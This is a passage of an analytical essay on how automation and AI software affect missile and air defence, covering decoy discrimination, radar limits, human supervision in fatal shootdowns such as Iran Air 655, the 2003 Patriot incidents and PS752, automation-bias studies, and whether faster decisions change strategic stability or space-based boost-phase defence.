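The defence can look for such a difference earlier or later, but either way it has little time. Air resistance slows light decoys when they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then only about a minute remains for an interception. In the boost phase the decoys are still on board, but modern solid-fuel missiles burn for only about three minutes, and many missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds after that. Wright adds that an attacker could mix in cheap boosters without warheads, which the defence couldn't identify before it had to commit its interceptors.

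Objects that fly close together are hard to tell apart even when they aren't meant to deceive. A radar can separate two objects along its line of sight only if they are at least c/(2B) apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the pulse's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it contains. With a bandwidth of 10 MHz that distance is 15 m, so a warhead and a piece of debris 5 m behind it merge into one echo. At 1 GHz the limit is 15 cm. Software can extract somewhat more detail from a merged echo, particularly over several pulses, but it can't recover detail the radar never recorded.

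In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for AI software to combine radar, satellite, video and intelligence data on space and missile threats. According to the solicitation, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and have trouble tracking new threats and keeping models of them up to date. The unit wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The alerts should carry confidence scores and suit workflows with a person in the loop, on the loop or not involved.

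Five seconds hardly matter against a missile that flies for half an hour. Against the Mach 2.5 missile, a five-second delay before each shot would leave time for two shots, and a two-second delay would leave time for three, even if nobody spent any time deciding. Peck reports exact figures for speed but none for accuracy, where the companies need only demonstrate "significant" improvements over current systems. For telling warheads from decoys, accuracy is harder to achieve than speed and probably more important.

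Suppose each warhead travels with nine decoys, and a classifier identifies 90 per cent of the warheads but mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for warheads. The defence then has to shoot at an average of fewer than two objects per warhead instead of ten. But it also ignores one warhead in ten, so of the 20 surviving warheads in the earlier example, an average of two would get through even if every interceptor hit its target.

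Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists better discrimination among possible uses of machine learning in missile defence, but public test results remain modest. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) reports in *Missile Defense System (MDS)* that the American homeland defence has shown it can handle a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Rivals have been working on better countermeasures, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists manoeuvring warheads, decoys and jammers.

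In February 2026, the Pentagon also put out a request for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. Collins (2026), who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that two prototype satellites would launch in 2029 to track missiles and distinguish among the objects they release.

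### Jamming and unfamiliar targets

Aircraft and cruise missiles can corrupt the radar's data, although they can't release balloons that keep pace with them through the air. A modern jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back altered copies, which add false peaks to the range profile or hide the real ones. Zhao and colleagues added four kinds of simulated jamming, in various combinations, to profiles of twelve types of aircraft. Their network, which separates the target's part of the signal from the jammer's before classifying it, identified 94 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with about 86 per cent for the best competing method. Their network's accuracy dropped to about 76 per cent when the jamming and the noise were each ten times as strong as the target's echo.

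That result is impressive for such a bad signal, but the conditions favoured the defence. The network was tested on the same four kinds of jamming it had trained on, and each profile contained only one target. An enemy would try to use a kind of jamming the network had not trained on and send several aircraft together.

A classifier needs to recognise when a target belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of their network on nine of the aircraft and tested whether it could reject the other three. Given one known and one unknown aircraft chosen at random, the network rates the unknown one as less familiar about 90 per cent of the time. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) mentions another approach, anomaly detection, in which the software focuses on one class of target and flags whatever doesn't fit. Neither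 method shows whether an unknown target is hostile, so the crew still has to decide whether to shoot.

### Does AI help the defender or the deceiver more?

One published comparison seems to favour the defender by a wide margin. In *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Journal of Defence Studies), Rahman (2025) simulated missile defences with and without AI in a region 500 km across, against single missiles, groups on random paths and stealthy missiles. Rahman reports that the AI system detected missiles sooner, raised fewer false alarms and intercepted more missiles, all with very high statistical significance.

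But Rahman chose the key performance figures beforehand, including an interception rate of 85 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without it. A significance test on data simulated from these figures only confirms the difference already built into them, and simulating more missiles would make the result look stronger. The false-alarm figures also conflict. Rahman assumes in the text that the AI system wrongly flags 50 per cent of harmless objects and the traditional one 15 per cent, but lists the same numbers in a table as missed threats, and then reports a test result in which the AI system has far fewer false alarms. At a rate of 50 per cent, the 10,000 civil tracks in the earlier example would set off 5,000 false alarms.

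Rahman simulated a mass attack of 100 missiles against each system, using a random number to decide each interception. The chance of success was set at 80 per cent for the AI system and 50 per cent for the other. The AI system stopped 70 missiles, a score that it should match or fall below only about once in a hundred runs, and the other system stopped 55. Because the simulation takes the interception rates as inputs, it can't show that AI improves them, though a method like this could estimate how much an improvement would help in a raid if someone had measured that improvement.

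Without good measurements, the best guide is what each side can learn about the other. In a long conventional war, the defender sees the same drones and missiles night after night. Each attack adds real signatures, and if updates really take hours, a new trick may work only a few times. The attacker also learns from what gets through, and can use AI to design better deceptions. Johnson warns that the networks that make synthetic training data can also make data to fool other systems. The defender still has the easier task, because the need to fly limits what an aircraft or missile can look like.

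Defenders get no such practice against a nuclear attack. A defender would probably meet the decoys in large numbers for the first time in the attack itself, with software trained on simulations, intelligence and whatever its sensors had picked up from the attacker's flight tests. The attacker also faces uncertainty, because it doesn't know how the defender's classifier works and its decoys may fail if it has never flown them. But it moves last, and besides making decoys that look like the warhead, it can make the warhead look like a decoy, for instance by hiding it in one of twenty identical balloons. If the sensors record no difference between the balloons, even a perfect classifier has only a one in twenty chance of picking the right one.

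## What human supervision amounts to when seconds count

Any classifier will sometimes mistake a harmless aircraft for an attacker, so armed forces usually have a person who can stop the shot. To do that well, the person needs enough time to form a judgement, information beyond the machine's own conclusion, and a real ability to refuse. An operator who lacks any of these may still press the button and be blamed for the result, but the system will fire at much the same targets as it would without an operator.

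A human supervisor improves the defence only by refusing false alarms more often than true ones. In the earlier example, the software watched about 10,000 tracks and raised 9.9 true alarms and 10 false ones. An operator who approves every alarm makes no difference. One who refuses half of them at random spares five innocent aircraft but also about five attackers. If the operator refused 90 per cent of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the true ones, the defence would fire at 9.4 attackers and one innocent aircraft. To do this, the operator needs information beyond the software's label, which is "hostile" for every alarm.

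### A survey of 28 systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that human supervision of air defences has gradually become less meaningful. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, from short-range guns such as Phalanx to defences against ballistic missiles. For each system, they described what it does by itself and how upgrades have changed this. Where they could, they also recorded how fast it responds and how many targets it can handle at once. They then studied the part operators played when three airliners and two friendly jets were shot down.

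They conclude that operators have gone from controlling these weapons to watching them, and that the few tasks left to them are extremely hard. They think control has become "meaningless", partly because nobody can deliberate at such speeds and partly because each upgrade has left people less to decide. They also think states have come to accept this reduced role as normal without ever debating it, which undermines the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

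Their strongest evidence is how little time supervisors have. Several short-range systems, including the French Crotale and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. If it did so within ten seconds, a supervisor would have 0.28 seconds for each target. A person could perhaps halt the whole system in that time but couldn't check a single target.

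However, these figures measure how fast the machines can fire. A crew often has longer, such as 79 seconds against the subsonic missile in the earlier table.

The information available to a crew is harder to measure. Patriot runs on more than 3.5 million lines of battle-management code, and the crew can learn little from a symbol on a screen about why the software chose it. A different kind of sensor can give the operator a reason to doubt the radar, at least when the target is close enough to see. Crotale's manufacturer added an infrared camera and claims that crews can now see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

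An operator's ability to refuse depends on what the operator is approving. A British defence minister told Parliament in 2014 that a person has to authorise Phalanx to fire. Since Phalanx can also fire by itself, "authorise" may mean only turning on its automatic mode. In that case, the operator has plenty of time to decide whether to turn the mode on but only seconds to refuse a particular shot.

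Bode and Watts worked from public material such as manufacturers' brochures, ministry factsheets and press reports. They acknowledge that governments keep many capabilities secret, and that a system may have an automatic mode its crews seldom use. They also chose their case studies because something had gone wrong. Nobody can tell from such cases how often operators stop a bad shot, since stopped shots rarely make the news. Watts was more cautious in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a parliamentary inquiry, writing that operators "appear" to have lost their grasp of events on some occasions, and that open sources generally can't confirm what part an operator plays in authorising a strike.

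Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, disagrees with this conclusion. It judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, shoot at munitions and not people, and let a person override them. The catalogue therefore supports only the claim that in some modes these machines can act faster than anyone can supervise them, which is narrower than its title suggests.

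### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system was highly automated, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data. The ship's tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily.

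The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. The mistake began when an operator checked for transponder signals around Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and picked up a military code that the airliner hadn't sent. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment kept listening at the same distance until someone adjusted it by hand. The operator reported an F-14, and the air-defence officers accepted this.

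Shortly before Captain Rogers fired, another member of the team began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. That person's console would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team attributed the error to fatigue, stress and possibly "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects data that don't fit. The officer advising Rogers passed the reports on without looking at his own console.

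Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly four of those minutes, but he was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns jammed. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had asked for permission to fire at 20 miles, but he waited for better evidence and fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away.

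Time summed up the leaked findings in the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*. People did misread correct data, but the equipment made this easier. The large screens Rogers relied on couldn't show altitude in real time. Bode and Watts add that Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and that the old one then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number could have seen an aircraft descending, although the official reviewers never managed to explain the false reports that the airliner was descending.

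Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unknown aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at his ship during a battle and not answering warnings. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, provides a rough comparison. According to Bode and Watts, its captain received the same radar data and decided the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane.

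Crowe's reasoning also gives grounds to doubt that a machine would have done better. Software wouldn't have wrongly reported that the airliner was descending. But if it had been programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, closed on the ship and ignored warnings, it would have shot down the airliner too.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. The Patriot system had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation (radar-seeking) missile flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had been trained to react quickly,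 engage early and trust the system.

The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. Patriot's criteria for this kind of missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably without a cockpit warning. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic.

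The board also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is direct evidence that a second look can be worth the delay. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found the crew had followed their procedures and rules.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before Patriot fired. Patriots still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives one account of what happened, by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. In his account, radar interference created the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to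 "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the jet.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each report had made the other operators more confident, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The precaution failed in this account as well as in Hawley's, where the officer had forgotten or never knew which mode the batteries were in.

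These shootdowns also show how alarms become unreliable when attackers are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot also shot down two friendly jets, so 18 per cent of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet it shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights.

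Automation caused these deaths more directly than it did those on the airliner, because the machine produced the wrong label. But people had chosen the broad criteria and prepared the crews badly. After the 1991 Gulf War, Hawley writes, the Army became overconfident in Patriot's automatic mode and cut both training and the experience level of its crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at tracking aircraft. Hawley had warned about the risks of automatic operation in 1992, in an early version of *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

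### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, a Revolutionary Guard crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people aboard. The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others, because Iran investigated its own forces and published little about what they did.

Iran's *Factual Report* traces the mistake to a Tor-M1 missile unit that its crew had moved without realigning, so every direction on the screen was 107 degrees too high. The operator saw a target at 250 degrees, roughly west-southwest. Subtracting the error gives 143 degrees, south-east, where the airport was. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian government team concluded that the airliner would have seemed to come from the direction of Iraq.

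Bode and Watts quote an Iranian commander as saying that air defence units had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles and that the operator mistook the airliner for one. They say the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the data. The operator tried to contact superiors for approval, but the message didn't get through. FlightGlobal reports that Iran's investigators also blamed the operator for firing without clear authorisation.

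Speed can't explain the most important error, the unit's misalignment. By Iran's account, the crew moved the unit at 04:54, more than an hour before the airliner took off, and the Canadian team wrote that the operator had six hours in which to notice the misalignment. The crew therefore had plenty of time to find it, and the ten seconds mattered because they left no time to recover from it. Misalignment can't fully explain the shootdown either, because four other flights had left the same airport since the move, according to FlightGlobal, and the unit hadn't fired at any of them.

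Much of the evidence needed to settle the matter is missing. *Forensic's Factual Analysis* criticises Iran for never explaining what the operator did to identify the aircraft, or how well the Guards had trained and supervised the crew. The team's chapter on *Command and Control Failures* adds that an Iranian military coordination centre had the airliner's flight details, but that Iran hasn't shown whether anyone passed them on. It is also unclear whether the unit was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts lean towards manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them. If they are right, a person made the fatal judgement using equipment that someone had set up wrongly.

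### What the operators lacked

| Aircraft | Time to decide | What the decision-maker didn't know | Could they hold fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Under a minute | The aircraft was climbing | Yes |
| British Tornado | About a minute | The jet's identification equipment had failed | Yes, but training discouraged it |
| US Navy F/A-18 (Hawley's account) | Not stated | The order would make Patriot fire | Yes, by leaving the launchers on standby |
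| Ukraine International 752 | About 10 seconds | The target was coming from the airport | Yes, and the rules required approval to fire |

The people deciding had little time, but they also lacked information that someone could have given them or that they could have checked beforehand. The airliner's altitude was on consoles a few feet from Captain Rogers. A working data link would have shown the Patriot crew the Tornado's surroundings. In cases like these, better connections and displays could save more aircraft than a few extra seconds would.

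Everyone in the table could also hold fire, at least formally. But refusing has a price, which a simple rule makes clear. Suppose that F is the harm from shooting down an innocent aircraft and M is the harm from letting a real attacker through. A commander who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible will fire when the probability of an attack is above

F / (F + M)

A commander who thinks losing the ship would be three times as bad as shooting down an airliner will fire once the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 25 per cent, even if it is more likely to be innocent.

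Captain Rogers had a recent example of the harm that holding fire could do. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet approach and did not fire at it, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then told captains that they didn't have to wait for the first shot. In all these cases the crews expected an attack, and Iran's air defences were on their highest level of alert. Refusing to fire is therefore hardest in a crisis, when a mistaken shot could do the most political damage.

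### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can show how often people defer to a machine that is wrong, which accident reports can't do because investigators arrive only after a disaster. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students carry out a simulated flight task that included monitoring gauges. Some had help from a computer that was usually right, while others had only the gauges. When the computer failed to point out a problem, the students using it noticed the problem about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

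An operator can miss something because the system didn't flag it, or act wrongly because the system prompted the action. Patriot crews were exposed to both failures. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the second error, although they had no reliable gauge against which to check the system's label.

Trust in AI seems to depend on experience with it, but does not rise steadily. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This fits Hawley's description of an Army that knew Patriot's automatic mode mainly from its apparent success in 1991, though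 one institution's history is weak evidence.

Neither experiment tested air defence crews, and no participant was under threat of missile attack. A trained crew might check more carefully than a student, or fear might make it check less. The type of system also matters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the common objections to software that advises commanders, but warns that a criticism of one kind of military system doesn't always apply to another. A staff officer reading a list of recommendations can ask for the reasons behind them, but a gun crew with six seconds to act can't, so any tendency to defer to the system will be harder to correct in the crew.

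### The case for automation

People make mistakes with or without machines to supervise. The false reports aboard the Vincennes came from a tired and frightened person, while the computer correctly recorded the airliner's climb. A simple "ascending" or "descending" indicator on the main screen might have prevented the error, and Admiral Crowe recommended that the Navy look into one. The Pentagon also planned to modify the Aegis displays and test operators' psychological fitness for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. These remedies use technology to support human judgement rather than to save time.

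Fatigue is another argument for automation. A general investigating the Patriot shootdowns described a crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at staying alert for long periods, and that it is often unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. But an operator without automation would have to stay alert for just as long and do more work during the minute of panic. Software is clearly better at keeping watch, even if it is worse at judging ambiguous targets.

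Hawley accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles caused no coalition deaths. The Board judged this a substantial success, although it considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft.

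Stricter human control can also lead to deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, Patriot crews could fire only with specific approval from the Air Force, even in self-defence. This protected pilots, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the rule effectively left Patriot unusable against them. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, soldiers on the ground could have died.

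It is hard to get crews to trust the machine only when it is right, but training can help. The Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's labels and has them practise situations like those of 2003. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army Research Laboratory recommended redesigning the automation so that operators have effective control, and building more expert crews. In 2017, Hawley saw real progress in the content of the training but little increase in its length, which still fell short of what research suggests for such a complex job.

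Even an expert crew needs time to ask for another radar look or check a flight schedule. It can do so in a minute, but with only six seconds it depends on work that people have already done, such as aligning the radar, narrowing the criteria for a hostile target and deciding when to leave the automatic mode off.

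## Incremental or qualitative change

A gun crew with six seconds to act relies on decisions that other people made beforehand, and crews have worked this way for decades. Newer software might therefore only do an old job better. It might also change what a defence can stop, or what rivals have to fear from it. A change of kind should meet at least one of three tests:

- Interception: automation makes it possible to stop something that people using the same sensors and interceptors could not have stopped.
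- Participation: a person no longer has time to take part in the decision to fire.
- Posture: a rival has reason to change the size of its nuclear forces, where it keeps them or how early it would fire them.

A change is incremental if the defence does the same job better. For example, better software might let a ship stop 95 per cent of incoming missiles instead of 90.

The interception test compares defences with similar radars and missiles because armed forces often buy new software and hardware together, and improvements due to the hardware can then be attributed to the software. The participation test concerns the decision about whether an attack is real and the defence should fire. A person who can't approve forty separate shots in ten seconds may still be able to make that decision. Only the posture test bears directly on strategic stability, and a planned defence can meet that test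 before intercepting anything.

### The case that little has changed

Computers have run missile defences for more than sixty years. In March 1961 Soviet engineers at a test range in Kazakhstan destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead with a computer-guided interceptor. By the 1970s the missile defence around Moscow also depended on computers. The United States briefly operated Safeguard that decade, and its last-resort interceptors had only seconds to reach a warhead. Automatic target recognition has supported defences since the 1970s too. Phalanx, which can fire by itself, entered service in 1980, and Patriot had an automatic mode by the 1991 Gulf War.

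Machines have long found targets, classified them, chosen weapons and fired. Better software does these jobs faster and more accurately, but it can't extend the radar horizon, shorten an interceptor's flight time or distinguish a warhead from a decoy when the sensors recorded no difference between them.

Johnson concludes that AI is unlikely to be a strategic game changer on its own. Johnson describes the likely gains in early warning as quantitative, since machine learning would let commanders collect and sort more data and might even give them more time to make an informed decision. Johnson expects little material effect on nuclear command and control, where states have used automation, but not autonomy, for decades. But Johnson thinks AI will probably reinforce the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons, speeding up war and leaving people less time to decide.

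Johnson's claim is about effects "in isolation", so it is compatible with a qualitative change that comes from the whole system. No country relies on a classifier alone for its defence, and a classifier that changes nothing when tested by itself could be the part that makes a large network of radars and interceptors work.

An old technology can still have caused a qualitative change when it arrived. Worry about Soviet missile defences in the 1960s helped persuade the United States to put several warheads on each missile, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit such defences. Computerised missile defence had therefore met the posture test half a century ago. Today's automation builds on those earlier systems, but it remains open whether more automation could have the same effect again.

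### How small steps could add up

The argument for a qualitative change is consistent with this history. It assumes that a person needs some minimum time to judge an attack, that new weapons and upgrades keep reducing the time available, and that the lost time is never restored. If all three assumptions hold, some upgrade will eventually leave the person less than the minimum, even if it removes no more time than earlier upgrades did.

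Suppose a person needs 15 seconds to look at the evidence and decide, and a defence currently allows 40. If each new generation of missile cuts that time by 5 seconds, the person can still take part after five generations, when exactly 15 seconds remain. The sixth generation leaves only 10 seconds, which is too few, though it cuts no more time than the earlier ones did. Bode and Watts described something similar in their survey of 28 systems. The number of shots a defence can take at one target also rises in sudden jumps as decisions get faster.

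The premise that crews never regain lost time is the weakest of the three. Better sensors give them more time, as when a radar on an aircraft detects a sea-skimming missile 235 km away instead of 28 km. Faster software can also give them more time, if commanders let them use the seconds it saves for checking.

But commanders may prefer to use fewer people. Dan Wald, who directs AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, told a missile defence symposium in August 2025 that AI could move the human from in the loop to on the loop for fire control. According to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), Wald thought this could cut the number of people needed from a dozen to two. Two people can check less than twelve can in the same time.

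The number of incoming missiles, as well as the speed of an attack, can make it impractical for people to make firing decisions. An attendee at a Pentagon industry day that week told Defense One that defenders used to plan for a dozen or so missiles from North Korea or Iran, and now had to consider possibly hundreds from Russia or China. Ten interceptors can be assigned to ten incoming missiles, one to each, in more than 3.6 million ways. With twenty of each, there are more than two billion billion ways. Even with an hour to check, no person could confirm that the software had picked the best assignment.

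A complex attack forces people to leave individual shots to machines, but they can still judge whether the attack is real unless they have too little time. That is a single question whether there are ten missiles or a thousand. A large attack may even be easier to recognise, because few other events look like hundreds of simultaneous launches, although the simulated strike that appeared on American warning displays in 1979 also looked large.

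### Ships and regional defences

On warships, automation met the interception test long ago. In the earlier example, a crew has to launch within 29 seconds to get even one shot at the Mach 2.5 missile, and sailors who plotted tracks by hand and passed reports by voice would have struggled to do so. Automation later met the participation test as well, since some short-range systems in automatic mode now take about six seconds from detection to engagement.

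Most of this happened before modern machine learning, which adds less. In the same example, a crew that already launches within three seconds could gain at most one more shot, an incremental gain by any of the tests.

Automated ship self-defence doesn't give an adversary reason to change its nuclear posture. A frigate that shoots down an anti-ship missile doesn't reduce the attacker's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The attacker may need faster missiles, or worry about enemy ships operating closer to its coast, but it can deal with both problems through its conventional forces.

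Regional missile defence protects bases, cities and allies in one part of the world. The American version relies on Aegis destroyers, Patriot, and THAAD, an army system that intercepts shorter-range ballistic missiles at high altitude. The crews at Al Udeid had about two minutes, which is enough time for a person to decide that an attack is real, especially an expected one, but not to approve dozens of shots one after another. Software can approve them all in time, but a few more operators working in parallel could approve many of them too. The result of the interception test is therefore borderline here, and people can still take part.

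Some of the recent improvement has come from learning between attacks. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's April hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), General Collins of the Missile Defense Agency described daily analysis of data from the fighting in the Middle East. Collins said operators had changed their tactics within a day of seeing the enemy change its own, and engineers had sent hundreds of updates to Aegis, THAAD and the command network over two years. A defence can improve very quickly this way without taking any decision away from people.

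Whether a regional defence meets the posture test depends on the rival. Patriot batteries in the Gulf don't threaten Russia's intercontinental missiles. But if a state has a few nuclear missiles, all aimed at its neighbours, the same kind of battery could remove much of its ability to retaliate and give it reason to respond.

Software could also turn a regional defence into part of a strategic one. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, describes proposals to use Aegis and an upgraded THAAD as extra layers against intercontinental missiles. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system for Golden Dome, the planned US homeland missile shield, could spread to American forces overseas. A rival observing a battery from outside would find it hard to tell whether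 it was defending an airfield or sending data to a homeland defence system.

### Interception in the boost phase

A ballistic missile is most vulnerable in the first minutes after launch, when its exhaust is bright and one hit can stop all its warheads and decoys because it hasn't released them yet. But a rocket interceptor generally has to launch from within 400 to 1,000 km of the intercept point. Interceptors on land or at sea therefore can't reach missiles launched from deep inside a large country, which is the main argument for putting interceptors in orbit.

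The American Physical Society, the largest organisation of physicists in the United States, has studied the timing in detail. Barton, Falcone and colleagues (2004), in *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense*, put the burn time of an intercontinental missile at roughly three minutes if it uses solid fuel and four if it uses liquid fuel. Even with state-of-the-art sensors, the defence would need 45 to 65 seconds or longer to detect the launch and work out the missile's direction well enough to aim. The missile could also reach the speed it needs to hit the United States as early as 40 seconds before its engines would normally stop. If B is the burn time and s the time needed to aim, both in seconds, the time left in that case is

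T = B − 40 − s

The defence has to fit both its decision and the interceptor's flight into T. In a technical supplement to the newer study, the American Physical Society (2025) modelled two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, and their burn times give the following results:

| Missile | Burn time | Time left to decide and reach it |
|---|---|---|
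| Hwasong-15 | 289 seconds | 184 to 204 seconds |
| Typical liquid-fuel missile | 240 seconds | 135 to 155 seconds |
| Typical solid-fuel missile | 180 seconds | 75 to 95 seconds |
| Hwasong-18 | 170 seconds | 65 to 85 seconds |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 120 seconds | 15 to 35 seconds |

Barton and colleagues considered it practically impossible for any interceptor rocket to reach a missile that burned for two minutes or less. Against missiles that burn longer, the interceptor's flight still uses up most of the remaining time. When the study first appeared, Space Daily reported its finding that even in the most optimistic scenarios the defence would have only seconds to decide whether to fire. The physicists included communications and resolving technical uncertainties in that decision time, so a person would get only some of those seconds.

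Automation would help a great deal here, because time spent deciding has a price in satellites. If the decision takes d seconds, the interceptor has T − d seconds to fly. The distance it can cover grows with that time, and the area within its reach grows with the square of the distance. The number of interceptors that the defence needs in orbit, N, therefore follows

N ∝ 1/(T − d)²

If an incoming missile leaves the defence 80 seconds to respond, a 30-second decision leaves 50 seconds for the interceptor's flight, and a 5-second decision leaves 75. The quicker decision lets each interceptor reach 50% farther and cover 2.25 times the area, so the defence needs fewer than half as many interceptors to protect the same area. A 60-second decision would require about fourteen times as many as the 5-second one. This calculation omits the time interceptors take to accelerate, which would add to the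 disadvantage of slow decisions.

A space-based defence needs many interceptors because the satellites carrying them in low orbit keep moving, and most are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Each stays within range of a given target for only seven to ten minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. Barton and colleagues estimated that defending against a single missile would take a thousand or more interceptors if the defence was to have a realistic time to decide. On the simple formula, cutting that decision time from 30 seconds to 5 would reduce a thousand interceptors to about 450.

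Space-based defence could therefore meet the interception test, because decisions at human speed might make the constellation too big to afford. Whether it meets the participation test is less clear. If the government was willing to pay for extra satellites, a person could have half a minute to decide whether to intercept a missile that burns for three minutes. Cost would then limit human involvement before physics did, which gives whoever pays for the constellation a strong reason to shorten or remove the human decision.

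Faster decisions wouldn't stop an attacker from launching several missiles from one area at nearly the same time to use up the few interceptors within reach, or from building missiles that burn faster. Barton and colleagues didn't assess whether the communications and battle management for such a defence were feasible, and they made generally optimistic assumptions about detection and tracking.

### Firing at a peaceful launch

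A rocket carrying a satellite can fly much like one carrying a warhead. Barton and colleagues found that in many cases the defence couldn't tell them apart in time, and would have to shoot at every rocket not known to be harmless before launch. A mistake would destroy another country's rocket, possibly with astronauts aboard.

If other countries launch 100 such rockets a year and the software wrongly fires at one in a thousand, it would shoot down a peaceful rocket once every ten years on average. If officials had cleared 95 of the 100 launches in advance, using announcements and pictures of the launch site, the average gap between mistakes would rise to 200 years. Clearing launches in advance would help far more than giving a person a few extra seconds to check the track. In a crisis, though, governments might stop announcing their launches or stop believing each other's announcements.

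A correct shot could also do harm. A hit on the booster might not disable the warhead, which could then fall short of its target, perhaps in a friendly country. The physicists thought it would be extremely difficult to time interceptions so that nothing fell on populated areas.

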